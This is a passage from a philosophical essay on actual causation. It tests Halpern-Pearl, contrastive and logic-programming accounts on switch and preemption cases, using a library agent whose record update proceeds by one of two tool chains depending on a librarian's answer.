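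Dyrkolbotn's other objection is harder to answer. Beckers and Vennekens support asymmetry by observing that a cause and its absence play different roles. Dyrkolbotn agrees but denies that this justifies the principle. We discover what role something plays by considering situations that did not occur, and asymmetry lets us change only the candidate cause. Perhaps the difference would show up if something else changed too. For example, if a tree had fallen across the unused track, the train would have arrived with the flip and not without it. Likewise, if the password for the second tool chain had expired, only an approval would have led to an updated record. If a difference in some relevant possible situation is enough, the approval passes, and so does anything else that Halpern's definition would count as a cause. Dyrkolbotn is inclined to say that the switch is a cause, at least where the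 equations record observed or assumed regularities and not laws of nature.

Beckers and Vennekens can reply that the password had not expired. Every backup relies on something that might have failed. If we may imagine that failure despite evidence against it, any switch can become a cause, which is their objection to Hall's 2007 treatment of backups. When the facts leave a failure open, they treat the relevant variable as undetermined and conclude that the event is possibly a cause. Dyrkolbotn finds undetermined variables appealing but remains unconvinced by asymmetry.

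The reply succeeds only in part. It gives a good reason to keep the rest of the library as it was when we ask what the approval did on that occasion. But the observation that a cause and its absence play different roles does not establish asymmetry, because it also fits Dyrkolbotn's reading. The argument for asymmetry is that one rule accounts for the hiker, the dog bite, the doctors and the engineer while still allowing for overdetermination. This argument is respectable, but it will do little to persuade someone who judges those cases differently.

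The reply also requires knowing whether the other path would have led to the same outcome, which is easier to check on a railway than in a library. An inspector can walk along the unused track, but it is harder to establish what a language model would have done after a refusal, because the second equation describes behaviour that nobody saw that day. If there is real doubt that the second chain would have started or finished, Beckers and Vennekens would themselves have to say that the approval was possibly a cause.

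## Halpern's definitions and the choice of variables

Asymmetry compares what follows from an approval with what follows from a refusal, without holding anything else fixed. The best-known definitions of an actual cause in causal models also let one hold other variables fixed, or even change them, while varying the candidate cause. Halpern and Pearl published two such definitions, in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern published a third in 2015. Under each of them, whether the approval counts as a cause of the outcome depends on which variables the model contains.

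### Holding the other path still

Christopher Hitchcock proposed a simpler test in 2001 that shows the basic idea. The candidate is a cause if it passes the but-for test along at least one causal path to the effect, with every variable off that path held at its actual value. Halpern considers this test perhaps the closest relative of his own 2015 definition.

In the library, one path runs from the approval through the first tool chain to the record. R2 lies off this path, and its actual value is 0. Hold it there and set A to 0:

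R1 = 0, R2 = 0 (held), S = 0 or 0 = 0.

The record keeps its old closing time, so the approval passes. It would fail along the path through R2, because R1 would stay at 1 and the record would change whatever the librarian answered, but it only has to pass along one path.

The same test identifies Suzy's throw as a cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, nothing hits the bottle and it stays whole.

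Testing one path at a time fails in other cases. Halpern gives a counterexample with the same structure as a case in which an agent responds to an approval by starting two chains at once, each of which writes the new closing time, and does nothing after a refusal. The approval is a but-for cause. But when Hitchcock's test is applied to the path through either chain, it holds the other chain at its actual value of 1. That chain updates the record anyway, so the approval fails the test. The Halpern-Pearl definitions avoid this problem because they also allow us to hold nothing fixed, which reduces them to the but-for test. Every but-for cause is therefore a cause under all three definitions.

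### The three definitions

Let X be the candidate cause, x its actual value and x′ some other value. X may be one variable or several taken together. Let E be the effect. All three definitions require that X = x and E both happened. They also require X to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would meet the other conditions. Without this requirement, if dropping a lit match caused a fire, dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

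The definitions differ in the condition between these two. In the formulas below, an arrow means that a variable is set by hand, and "gives" is followed by the result that the equations then yield.

**Original (2001).** Divide the variables into two groups, W and Z, with X in Z. There must be an alternative value x′ and some values w for the variables in W such that:

- (a) X ← x′, W ← w gives not-E;
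- (b) X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← actual values gives E, for every selection Z′ from Z.

**Updated (2005).** Condition (a) stays the same. Condition (b) becomes stricter:

- (b) X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← actual values gives E, for every selection W′ from W and every selection Z′ from Z.

**Modified (2015).** There must be an alternative value x′ and some set of variables W such that:

- X ← x′, W ← actual values gives not-E.

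Condition (a) is the but-for test under altered circumstances. Under the original and updated definitions, these circumstances may be quite unlike what happened. Condition (b) limits this freedom by requiring that the candidate cause still bring about the effect in those circumstances, even if we return parts of the process to their actual values.

Billy's throw shows why the check is necessary. Suppose Suzy had not thrown. The bottle would have shattered if Billy threw and stayed whole if he did not, so his throw satisfies (a). But his rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we restore that fact while Suzy's throw is still absent, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw fails (b).

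A different story led to the 2005 revision. A prisoner dies if one man loads another's gun and the other shoots, or if a third man loads and shoots his own gun:

Death = (Loaded and Shot) or Third

The first man loads the gun, the second does not shoot, and the third kills the prisoner. Under the original definition, loading the unused gun is a cause of death, because we may set Shot to 1 and Third to 0, and the death then depends on the loading. The updated definition also requires that, with the gun loaded, death still follows if we make either change alone. With Third set to 0 and Shot at its actual value of 0, Death = (1 and 0) or 0 = 0, so the loading is no longer a cause.

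Halpern's modified definition then removed the need for such checks by allowing us to hold variables only at the values they actually took. He made this change because people who argue that Suzy and not Billy broke the bottle point to the fact that her rock hit it and his did not. The second half of the condition now holds automatically, because the candidate cause and the held variables all keep their actual values. Beckers argues that this is the only one of the three definitions that can naturally be read as the old idea of a necessary element in a sufficient set, because under the other two, the circumstances that are supposed to help bring about the effect may never have occurred.

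The witness consists of the set W, the values at which we hold its variables, and the alternative value x′, which together make the test succeed. In the witness for Suzy's throw under the modified definition, we hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit, and the alternative value is that Suzy does not throw.

If X consists of several variables, each of their actual values is "part of a cause". In the dry forest, the lightning and the match are each part of a cause, because the fire does not depend on either one alone, whatever facts we hold fixed. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause by itself under the other two.

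### One variable for the route

The simplest model of the library puts the single route variable between the approval and the record, with 0 again standing for neither chain:

Route = 1 if A = 1, and Route = 2 if A = 0

S = 1 if Route is 1 or 2, and S = 0 if Route is 0

In the actual case, A = 1, Route = 1 and S = 1. The modified definition gives two ways to test the approval:

- Hold nothing and set A to 0. Then Route = 2 and S = 1.
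- Hold Route at 1 and set A to 0. Then S = 1.

The record changes both times, so the approval is not a cause. Under the original and updated definitions, we may also set Route to other values. Setting it to 2 leaves S at 1. If we set it to 0, neither chain completes. S is then 0 when A is 0, which satisfies (a), but also when A is 1, which violates (b).

The approval is not part of a cause either. Route = 1 is a but-for cause by itself, since setting Route to 0 leaves the old closing time in place. The minimality condition therefore rules out adding anything to it, including the approval.

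No answer from the librarian produces the value 0, but the model needs it to distinguish the first chain from the approval, as the majority wanted. With this value included, the first chain is a cause of the end state and the approval is not. If it were removed, the approval would still not be a cause, but neither would the first chain, because nothing in the model could prevent the update. The one-variable models of the railway in Halpern and in Halpern and Pearl have only "left" and "right" as values. In those models the flip is not a cause, as expected, but neither would the train's journey along the right-hand track be one.

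### One variable for each chain

In the earlier equations R1 = A, R2 = not-A, and S = R1 or R2, the actual values are A = 1, R1 = 1, R2 = 0 and S = 1. The modified definition, like Hitchcock's test, lets us hold R2 at its actual value of 0. Setting A to 0 then makes R1 = 0, so S = 0. The approval is therefore a cause of S = 1, and its witness is a refusal after which the second chain does not complete.

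The same witness works under the other two definitions. For (b), we set A to 1 and R2 to 0. Then R1 = 1 and S = (1 or 0) = 1, and returning R1 to its actual value changes nothing. The updated definition also requires us to check the case where we do not set R2 by hand. R2's equation then gives not-1 = 0, so S is again 1.

Had the librarian refused, the actual values would have been A = 0, R1 = 0, R2 = 1 and S = 1. Hold R1 at 0 and set A to 1:

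R1 = 0 (held), R2 = not-1 = 0, S = 0 or 0 = 0.

Her refusal would then have been a cause of the new closing time under the modified definition, and so under the other two as well. This consequence embarrassed the defenders of transitivity, and it arises here even though none of the three definitions assumes transitivity. Halpern finds the same result for the railway but sets it aside because a train that stays off the left-hand track with the switch set to the left is less normal than what happened. His "no" in this model therefore depends on normality.

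### One variable for each possible block

A third model records whether anything would have blocked each chain and leaves out which one completed. B1 is 1 if something blocks the first chain, and B2 is 1 if something blocks the second. A rule that enforces refusals would set B2 to 1. In the example, both variables are 0 whatever the librarian answers.

S = (A and not-B1) or (not-A and not-B2)

With A = 1, this gives S = (1 and 1) or (0 and 1) = 1. Now apply the modified definition by holding both blocks at 0 and setting A to 0:

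S = (0 and 1) or (1 and 1) = 1.

Their values do not change with the answer, so holding only one of them fixed, or neither, gives the same result, and the approval is therefore not a cause.

Under the original and updated definitions, we may set B2 to 1, as if the library had enforced refusals:

- With A = 0, S = (0 and 1) or (1 and 0) = 0.
- With A = 1, S = (1 and 1) or (0 and 0) = 1.

If B2 is set back to 0 while A is 1, S also stays at 1, so the updated definition's extra check succeeds. The approval is a cause under both definitions because it would have made a difference if someone had been enforcing refusals.

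Under the modified definition, the approval is still part of a cause. Changing both A = 1 and B2 = 0 makes S 0, as the first line of the list shows, but changing either one alone leaves S at 1. The librarian's approval (A = 1) and the absence of a block on the second chain (B2 = 0) therefore form a minimal joint cause.

The table collects the verdicts on whether the approval caused the end state.

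| Test | One variable for the route | One for each chain | One for each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No |
| Hitchcock's test | No | Yes | No |
| Original definition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Updated definition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Modified definition, cause | No | Yes | No |
| Modified definition, part of a cause | No | Yes | Yes |

Halpern presents the result for blocked tracks as an advantage of his new definition. One earlier remedy for the updated definition was to disregard circumstances less normal than the actual ones, such as a block on a clear track. Schumacher pointed out in 2014 that this fails if both tracks are blocked. In the library, suppose that both chains are broken, the librarian approves and the record stays at four o'clock. If we set B2 to 0, so that the second chain works, a refusal would have led to the update. Under the updated definition, her approval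 therefore caused the record to stay as it was. The remedy does not exclude this circumstance, because a working chain is more normal than a broken one. Under the modified definition, we cannot suppose that the second chain works, so the approval is not a cause of the failure.

The advantage depends on a firm line between a cause and a part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his definition, and Beckers reports that Halpern suggested in 2016 treating "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms. If we do, the approval is a cause in the model with blocks, and the modified definition agrees with the other two. If we keep them distinct, the approval is not a cause, but neither is the lightning in the forest fire, since it too is only part of one. Neither choice lets us say both that the lightning caused the fire and that the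 approval did not cause the update.

### A change of representation

Merely redescribing the library raises the question of whether the answer should change. Halpern and Pearl consider the same question about the railway and reply, "It can and it should!" They think that replacing one track variable with two changes the story, because two variables represent the tracks as independent mechanisms, and one can fail without affecting the other. An engineer who has such a failure in mind has a reason to name the position of the switch as a cause of the arrival. They concede that the flip is not a legitimate cause if every mechanism is certain to work.

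They also let a modeller add a list of allowable settings, meaning the combinations of values that the definition may consider. If the list excludes a refusal after which the second chain fails to complete, the witness from the two-chain model is no longer available and the approval is no longer a cause. The modeller can therefore keep the finer description and still reject the verdict, provided she is willing to rule out such a failure.

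Another of their examples shows how much the verdict depends on this list. Fred loses a finger in a factory accident, surgeons sew it back on, and a month later it works. The accident did not cause the finger to work. Now add to the model a loan shark who might have been waiting outside to cut off Fred's finger and throw it away. He was not there, but if he had been, the accident would have saved the finger by sending Fred to hospital first. Under the updated definition, this is enough to make the accident a cause of the working finger. Halpern and Pearl answer that if the loan shark is pure fantasy, the modeller should exclude him, and if such attacks are common, the verdict is reasonable. In the library, B2 has the same role as the loan shark. Nobody was enforcing refusals, and the modeller decides whether to consider what would have happened if someone had been.

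They don't think this entitles anyone to adjust a model until it gives the answer they want. When models of the same story give different answers, it is usually because the story left out a detail that each model fills in differently. Their example is soldiers who hear the same order from a sergeant and a major. If the soldiers first check whether the major has spoken and ignore the sergeant if he has, only the major's order is a cause. If they combine the orders and follow the major in a conflict, both orders are causes. People who disagree about the cause are then disagreeing about how the soldiers respond to orders, which one could investigate.

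This works well for the soldiers, because the two models describe different procedures. It works less well for the library. Add R1 and R2 to the model with blocks:

R1 = A and not-B1

R2 = not-A and not-B2

S = R1 or R2

We added only a note of which chain completed, and the record still depends on the approval and the blocks exactly as before. But we can now hold R2 at 0, so under the modified definition the approval becomes a cause, where before it was only part of one. Halpern defends a similar change in the forest fire example, where extra variables record whether the lightning, the match or both started the fire. He says that including them suggests that we care about the mechanism as well as the fire.

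He goes further and adds only one such variable, for a fire that started from the match without lightning. The lightning is then a cause and the match is not even part of one. He accepts this because the model now shows interest only in whether the fire was due to lightning. The corresponding models of the library each leave out one chain:

- Record only the second chain, with R2 = not-A and S = A or R2. Hold R2 at 0 and set A to 0. Then S = 0 or 0 = 0, and the approval is a cause.
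- Record only the first chain, with R1 = A and S = R1 or not-A. Whenever A is 0, S = 1 whatever the value of R1, and the approval is not a cause.

Both models describe the same agent and include the same events after each answer. If the choice between them reflects what the modeller cares about, the verdict depends on that interest as well as on the facts of the library. The description of the end state also doesn't mention the route. By Halpern's own reasoning, someone who asks only why the record shows five o'clock has little reason to include the chains.

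### The variable with nine values

Hall objects that separate failures do not require separate variables. One variable with nine values can represent the same failures, and in that model the switch is not a cause.

In the library, each chain can be idle, complete or break down, so two variables with three values each describe nine combinations. If we hold the second chain at "idle" and change the approval to a refusal, both chains are idle and the record stays at four o'clock, so the approval is a cause.

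A single variable can replace the two, with their nine combinations as its values. An approval sets it to "first complete, second idle", and a refusal sets it to "first idle, second complete". The record changes in both cases. Holding the variable at its actual value keeps the first chain complete, so the record still changes. Setting it to "both idle", as the original and updated definitions allow, leaves the old closing time in place after either an approval or a refusal, which violates (b). The approval is therefore not a cause under any of the three definitions, although the model includes every breakdown that the pair of variables could represent.

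This refutes the claim that the finer model's verdict is justified because the model allows for more failures. It does not show that the two models are equivalent. Hall's single variable can describe the same situations as the pair of variables, but it cannot represent the same interventions. Halpern and Pearl intend each equation to represent a distinct mechanism that someone could alter without altering the others. If the library cancels the second chain's password, for example, the first chain still responds to the librarian. The two-variable model represents this as an intervention on one variable. No intervention on Hall's nine-valued variable can represent it, because setting that variable fixes the state of both chains.

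They would therefore have to reply that the two chains are separate mechanisms and that Hall's variable hides this. This reply seems right where the chains use different tools and credentials.

### A program that looks for causes

Researchers who want software to find causes face the same choice. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) study agents that learn by trial and error and need to know which objects affected an outcome. They object that existing definitions identify far too many causes. In their example, a pusher at position 49 moves a block from position 50 to 52, while an obstacle sits behind them at position 20. Under those definitions, the obstacle counts as a cause of the block's movement because it could have been placed in front.

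They therefore sort every possible situation into groups according to which variables matter there. In a group labelled "pusher", the outcome depends only on the pusher, no matter how the obstacle varies within the group. Each group's score is the number of situations in it times the number of variables in its label, and the program searches for the grouping with the lowest total score. An event is then a functional actual cause if it happened, some alternative to it would have changed the outcome with other facts held as they were, and the actual situation falls in the group labelled with the event's variable. Under this definition, the obstacle is a cause only when it is in the way.

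Chuck and colleagues checked the definition with an exhaustive search on standard examples, including the rejoining tracks. Their model has one variable for the track, with values for left, right and breakdown. They noticed that nothing in the usual version of the example could cause a breakdown, so they added a variable for whether one occurs. In every lowest-cost grouping they report, the cause of the arrival is either the track or the absence of a breakdown, never the switch.

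This agrees with the majority but gives it little extra support, because the flip is also not a cause in this model under any of the three Halpern-Pearl definitions, and Chuck and colleagues did not try a version with a variable for each track. Their check against the literature is also less secure than it appears. In another example, a gang leader and an obedient follower both shoot a victim, and the program identifies only the leader as a cause. Chuck and colleagues count this as agreement with Rosenberg and Glymour, who discussed the case in 2018, but Rosenberg and Glymour call that verdict "morally intolerable" in the passage that Beckers quotes.

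We learn more from the added variable than from the verdict. The breakdown stops the train on either track, so the engineer cannot avoid it by choosing the other one. In the library, it would correspond to a fault in the record itself, which would stop both chains. A block on only one track would give the model with B1 and B2, where the choice of route can matter.

### What rule could govern the choice

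Halpern and Pearl say that a model needs enough variables to express every situation the modeller considers reasonable. This requirement is sensible, but it cannot settle the dispute, because Hall's variable and the pair of variables both meet it.

A stricter rule would assign one variable to each mechanism that someone could disable separately. To apply it, the library's technicians could cancel the second chain's credentials in a test copy and see whether the first chain still works. If both chains make the same database call with different settings, no such test will separate them, so a single route variable is appropriate and the approval is not a cause. This rule at least bases the choice of variables on a test rather than on the answer one hopes for.

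Where the chains are separable, though, the rule allows both the model with R1 and R2 and the model with B1 and B2. Under the modified definition, the approval is a cause in one model and only part of a cause in the other. Halpern and Pearl wrote their defence for the updated definition, under which the two models give the same result. Both models allow for separate failures, so that feature cannot explain why their results differ under the modified definition.

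The difference comes from what the value 0 means. B2 = 0 means that nothing would have stopped the second chain, which is true whatever the librarian answers. R2 = 0 means that the second chain did not complete, which is true only because she approved and the agent never started it. If we hold R2 = 0 fixed while supposing that she refuses, we imagine a chain that should have run and did not. We could rule this out by holding fixed only facts that do not depend on the candidate cause. The approval would then no longer be a cause in the model with R1 and R2, but Suzy's throw would also no longer be a cause of the broken bottle. Her throw is a cause under the modified definition only if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and it did not hit only because hers arrived first.

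One could also trust only verdicts that stay the same under small changes to a model. Beckers compares definitions this way. In each of his versions of the prisoner example, one man loads a gun, its owner does not shoot, and a third man kills the prisoner. Under the updated definition, the loading is not a cause if the owner's restraint has nothing to do with the third man, but it is a cause if the owner did not shoot because the third man was shooting. Under the modified definition, the loading becomes part of a cause if the third man shot only because the owner did not. Beckers thinks the loading should never count, because nobody fired that gun.

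His own definition handles these variations consistently, but it also counts the approval as a cause when the model has one variable for each chain and not when it has a single variable for the route. If a verdict must be stable across models, neither his definition nor the modified one would give a verdict on the switch unless the library's engineering rules out one of the models. When the chains can fail separately, no rule about variables distinguishes the approval from Suzy's throw, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from elsewhere.

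## The case for saying the approval causes only the route

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. "Did the approval cause the update?" doesn't specify how much of what happened counts as the update, or what the librarian would have done instead of approving. Once someone specifies both, the answer may be that the approval caused the record to change by one route rather than another, but did not cause it to show five o'clock.

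### Adding the route to the effect

Suppose the first tool chain finishes at 10:02 and leaves an entry in the log. One could describe the result in two ways:

- The record shows five o'clock.
- The first chain changed the record to five o'clock at 10:02 and left this log entry.

If the librarian had refused, the record would still show five o'clock, but the first chain would not have changed it. In the model, the longer description requires both R1 and S to be 1. Since R1 = A and S is 1 in any case, whether that description is true depends only on A. The approval therefore passes the but-for test for the longer description but not for the shorter one.

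Both sides already accept this, but the longer description also suggests a way to resist the three-line argument without giving up transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* illustrates it with an example from James Woodward. Tom puts potassium salt in a fireplace and Dick tosses in a match. A purple fire starts, spreads and kills Harry. The salt caused the purple fire, and the purple fire caused Harry's death, yet the salt does not seem to have caused his death. Someone who distinguishes events finely can split the middle step in two. The salt caused the fire to be purple, but Harry died because the fire blazed, so the salt's effect is not the cause of his death. In the same way, the approval caused the change to go through the first chain, but the record shows five o'clock because a change went through at all.

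The split is harder to defend in the library case. In the fire case, the salt caused the colour and the match caused the fire, so the two parts of the middle step have separate causes. In the library, the approval started the only chain of events that occurred. The closest equivalent to the match is the agent's readiness to change the hours after either answer, which the log doesn't show.

There is also a dispute about whether the two halves are different events. *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (Montminy and Russo, 2015) discusses an example from Ernest Sosa in which a gun goes off and kills someone. The loud noise is the shot, so if the shot caused the death, the loud noise did too. That sounds wrong because the victim would have died even if a silencer had made the shot quiet. On this view, "the update" and "the first chain's update at 10:02" name one event, and whatever caused one caused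 the other. Anyone who says that the approval caused only the route must then say that the end state is not that event. This seems right, since the record still shows five o'clock long after the chain has finished, and another chain could have left it in the same state.

Whether the route is part of the effect depends on what someone wants explained. A resident who comes in at half past four on Saturday doesn't care which chain changed the hours, but a colleague who was editing the record at 10:02 and lost her work does. In *Events and Their Counterparts*, McDonnell (2015) connects such shifts with how strictly we judge whether an event in another possible situation is the same event. By a loose standard, the second chain would have made the same update, so the update did not depend on the approval. By a strict standard, the second chain would have made a different update, so the actual one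 did depend on the approval. McDonnell argues that an unnoticed change of standard helps explain why transitivity appears to fail in some well-known examples.

### How much detail is too much

If every detail belongs to the effect, nearly everything counts as a cause of it. Lewis's example is a distant planet whose gravity very slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock, and so the way the bottle shatters. In the library, somebody watching a video on the same network might delay the first chain by a few milliseconds. If the exact finishing time is part of the update, the video is one of the update's causes.

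Lewis avoids this by requiring more than a minute influence, and Montminy and Russo do the same. On their account, one event causes another if some relevant alternative to the first would have led to something significantly different from the second. They admit that "significantly" is vague. When John McEnroe tenses up before a serve and serves awkwardly, his tension affects how he serves, but he would have served anyway. They think there is no definite answer to whether the tension caused the serve, so a speaker may say that it did or that it didn't. If "the update" includes the log entry as well as the new closing time, the approval could be a borderline cause of the same kind.

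They also object to building the detail into events themselves. Suppose McEnroe's awkward serve disappoints the crowd. A graceful serve would not have, so on a fine-grained view, the cause was his awkward serve and not his serve. But an extremely awkward serve would have amused them, so the cause was his moderately awkward serve. A serve with his other hand would have puzzled them, so it was his moderately awkward left-handed serve, and so on. Most ordinary causal statements would then be false, because nobody knows which details to include. This is a good reason not to treat every detail as essential to an event. People can still ask about a more detailed effect when they care about the detail, as the colleague does.

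### Approval rather than refusal

Jonathan Schaffer specifies the alternatives instead of refining the effect. As Weber and De Bal (2015) explain in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, he holds that causation relates four things, not two, so that c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. In *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010), Schaffer says that such a claim is typically true if and only if e* would have occurred had c* occurred.

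One argument for the extra places is that without them some causal questions have no definite answer. Christopher Hitchcock's example is Jane, who smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Moderate smoking promotes cancer compared with not smoking, but helps prevent it compared with heavy smoking. The effect must also be compared with an alternative. If Pablo chooses blue paint rather than red, his choice causes the canvas to be blue rather than red, but not blue rather than green.

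Schaffer's test gives two verdicts on the library:

- Approval rather than refusal caused the first chain to run rather than the second. This is true, because a refusal would have started the second chain.
- Approval rather than refusal caused the record to show five o'clock rather than four. This is false, because the record would have shown five o'clock after a refusal.

So far this is the but-for test with the alternatives written out. The contrasts are more useful in the three-line argument. Its first premise compares the first chain with the second, which a refusal would have started. Its second premise compares the first chain with no chain at all, since the record would have been the same if the second had run. Schaffer accepts transitivity only if both premises compare the middle event with the same alternative, and here they don't. He treats the dog bite the same way. The bite made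 the man press the button with his left hand rather than his right, but the bomb went off because he pressed the button rather than walking away.

Schaffer needs definite alternatives for this, and "the first chain did not complete" is not definite enough. Approval rather than refusal makes R1 equal to 1 rather than 0. R1 being 1 rather than 0 makes S equal to 1 rather than 0, because R2 stays at 0 if we set R1 to 0 directly. The contrast in R1 looks the same in both claims, yet approval rather than refusal makes no difference to S. Schaffer could answer that R1 = 0 covers two situations, one in which the second chain runs (route 2) and one in which neither chain runs (route 0). The single variable for the route distinguishes them, since the first claim compares route 1 with route 2 and the second compares route 1 with route 0. Someone who thinks in contrasts therefore has a reason to prefer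 that variable, and in a model that uses it, the approval is not a cause of the end state under any of the Halpern-Pearl definitions.

### A third answer

If the librarian can also stay silent, and the agent changes nothing until she replies, her answer has three possible values. The equations become:

R1 = 1 if she approves, and 0 otherwise

R2 = 1 if she refuses, and 0 otherwise

S = R1 or R2

After an approval or a refusal, S is 1 as before. If she stays silent, S = 0 or 0 = 0.

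| Her answer | Difference to the route | Difference to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rather than refusal | First chain rather than second | None |
| Approval rather than silence | First chain rather than neither | Five o'clock rather than four |
| Refusal rather than silence | Second chain rather than neither | Five o'clock rather than four |

Compared with silence, approval is a but-for cause of the end state, and refusal would have been one too. This is an uncomfortable result if she would have meant "not at all" by refusing, since she could have kept the old hours by ignoring the request but not by rejecting it. But it describes the agent correctly, and someone who compared approval only with refusal would miss it.

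Weber and De Bal describe the same pattern in genetics. Guinea pigs with the gene pair BB or Bb are black, and those with bb are white. Having BB rather than bb causes an animal to be black, but having BB rather than Bb does not. "BB caused it to be black" is therefore unclear unless the alternative is named. "bb caused it to be white" is clear on its own, because either alternative would have made the animal black. Approval and refusal are like BB and Bb, and silence is like bb. If the librarian had stayed silent, the claim that her silence caused the record to stay at four o'clock would be clear without a named alternative.

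The accounts disagree when nobody names the alternative to approval. *Causation and contrast classes* (Northcott, 2008) allows a class of alternatives, but treats causation as well defined only if all of them, or none of them, are related to the alternative effects in the right way. A class that contains both refusal and silence fails this requirement, so whether the approval caused the new closing time has no answer until someone narrows the class. For Montminy and Russo, an event is a cause if at least one relevant alternative to it has a significantly different result. They always count the complete absence of an event as relevant, so if the librarian can simply not reply, the approval is a cause of the end state, whatever alternative the people discussing it have in mind.

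Montminy and Russo would also object to calling this a difference in how people talk. Schaffer changes the story of the dog so that it was about to bite off the man's head. Biting off a finger rather than his head then does cause the explosion, because otherwise he would have been dead. Montminy and Russo reply that this adds a fact to the story rather than changing the conversation about it. Similarly, whether the librarian can leave a request unanswered, and what the agent does then, are facts about the library, so two people who disagree about the approval may be assuming different facts.

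A neutral answer is also a problem for earlier work on Hall's engineer. In *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality*, Gelfond, Fandinno and Balai (2023) point out that if the switch has a neutral position, or there is a third track that doesn't rejoin, most analyses need a different model or give completely different answers. They write their own analysis in a form of answer set programming, in which a programmer states rules with exceptions and the computer works out what follows. In their version, the switch starts at left, the engineer flips it to the right, and the train does not arrive if the switch is in neutral.

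Their definition of a cause counts only derivations of the arrival that use no unnecessary causal rules. The arrival requires only that the switch not be in neutral when the train reaches it. This can be derived from the flip, but also from the switch having started at left and nobody having put it in neutral. The second derivation is simpler, so the train's approach is the only cause of the arrival.

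If the switch started in neutral, every derivation of the train's arrival would need the flip. Gelfond and colleagues also require that the effect follow from what people have done up to the time of the cause. With the train already approaching, the arrival follows only once the engineer flips the switch, so under their definition the flip would be the cause. An agent that waits for an answer is like this switch, because the update follows only once the librarian replies to its request, so either reply would be the cause. An agent that goes on to the second chain unless she approves is like the switch that starts at left, so her approval is not a cause.

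### Who chooses the alternative

In a 2015 talk, *Contrastive Causation*, Reiss argues that contrasts solve the harder puzzles only if we can say which alternatives are admissible. He thinks the context of a claim determines which ones are, and that once we know the context, the contrasts are redundant.

In law, context can determine which alternative a cause is compared with. When a court asks whether a boy drowned because a lifeguard napped, it compares napping with keeping watch, not with going off for a cigarette. Schaffer takes lawful conduct as the alternative in such cases. But this rule doesn't select an alternative in the library case if the librarian was free either to refuse the request or to ignore it.

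Reiss's objection seems fair, because once someone asks whether the approval made a difference compared with a refusal, the ordinary but-for test gives the answer. But people often leave the alternative out, and writing it down shows them what they were disagreeing about. Philosophers also dispute whether an unstated alternative is part of the meaning of "cause" or only part of the conversation around it, as Schaffer explains in *Causal Contextualisms* (2013). In *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism* (2022), Céspedes and Baumann defend a version of the contrastive view that they consider compatible with the ordinary two-place view. The approval makes the same difference to the record whichever view is right.

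Suzy's throw is a more serious problem. By Schaffer's test, her throwing rather than not throwing did not cause the bottle to shatter rather than stay whole, because Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway. At most, it caused her rock rather than Billy's to shatter the bottle, so her throw, like the approval, caused only the route. The word "typically" in the test allows exceptions without identifying them. Other accounts face the same difficulty. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, say that no earlier definition based on structural equations handles both switches and preemption, and propose one that combines dependence with production.

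### Enabling the update without producing it

*Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs* (Cabalar and Fandinno, 2016) does treat Suzy and the engineer differently. It illustrates its main distinction with James Bond. A drug in his drink will paralyse him unless he has taken an antidote, which MI6 gives him every day except on holidays. On a holiday, Dr. No drugs his drink and Bond is paralysed. The holiday passes the but-for test, because Bond would have been fine on any other day. But Cabalar and Fandinno say that only the drug produced the paralysis. The holiday was an enabler, meaning that it removed something that would have stopped the drug from working.

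They write out the justification of each result as a formula, in which ~A marks a route that A blocked and ~~A marks a route that A enabled. Two negations do not cancel out, so an enabler remains distinct from a productive cause, which appears without any negation. Leaving aside the order of the steps, the formula for the library's end state is:

(request × ~~A × first chain) + (request × ~A × second chain)

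The multiplication signs join things that work together, and the plus sign separates alternative routes. The agent's request takes the place of the approaching train and is a productive cause, while the approval enables the first chain and blocks the second. Suzy's throw, by contrast, appears in the formula for the broken bottle without a negation, so it is a productive cause. Billy's throw appears only in routes that were blocked.

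This result depends on how Cabalar and Fandinno write the rules. They assume that a coming train takes the right-hand track unless the switch is against it, and concede that this is debatable. The assumption suits an approval gate that holds back a chain otherwise ready to run. It is less suited to a gate that waits for a "yes" and then starts the chain, because there the approval looks more like the drug than the holiday.

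They also consider what happens if we do not care which route the train took. In the library, we would give both chains the same name:

request × (~~A + ~A) × chain = request × chain

The approval disappears because ~~A + ~A always equals 1 in their algebra. The approval is therefore not even an enabler of the end state, which matches what they think is probably the most common intuition about the engineer.

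They are not fully satisfied with this, because the switch is still only an enabler of the train's taking the right-hand track, and they would like to call it a cause. They suggest letting the two negations cancel out for variables like the switch, so that ~~A = A. The approval would then be a cause of the first chain's running, and would still drop out of the formula for the end state, since A + ~A = 1. It would therefore cause only the route, but this result requires giving both chains the same name. If the chains have separate names, A stays in the formula without a negation, and the approval is a productive cause of the end state as well.

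## Whether a switch differs from an unused backup

Anyone who denies that the approval is a cause has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people who plainly did cause something. The hardest case comes from Hitchcock (2001), *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. A trainee assassin is on his first mission. He is an excellent shot, but his supervisor stands by to shoot the victim herself if he loses his nerve and doesn't fire. He fires, and the victim dies.

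The victim would have died without the trainee's shot, so the shot fails the but-for test. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) still reports near-consensus that the trainee's shot is a cause and the engineer's flip is not. Both acts start one route to a result and keep another from starting, so if these judgments are right, something else must distinguish the two cases.

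### One more variable

One proposal is that the supervisor's shot depends on both the trainee's restraint and her own readiness to shoot, which we can call G. In the library, G is the agent's standing readiness to go on after a refusal, and in the running example it is 1.

| Variable | Assassins | Library |
|---|---|---|
| A | The trainee fires | The librarian approves |
| R1 | His bullet is on its way | The first tool chain completes |
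| G | The supervisor is ready to fire if he does not | The agent is ready to go on after a refusal |
| R2 | The supervisor fires | The second tool chain completes |
| S | The victim dies | The record shows five o'clock |

The two structures differ in one equation:

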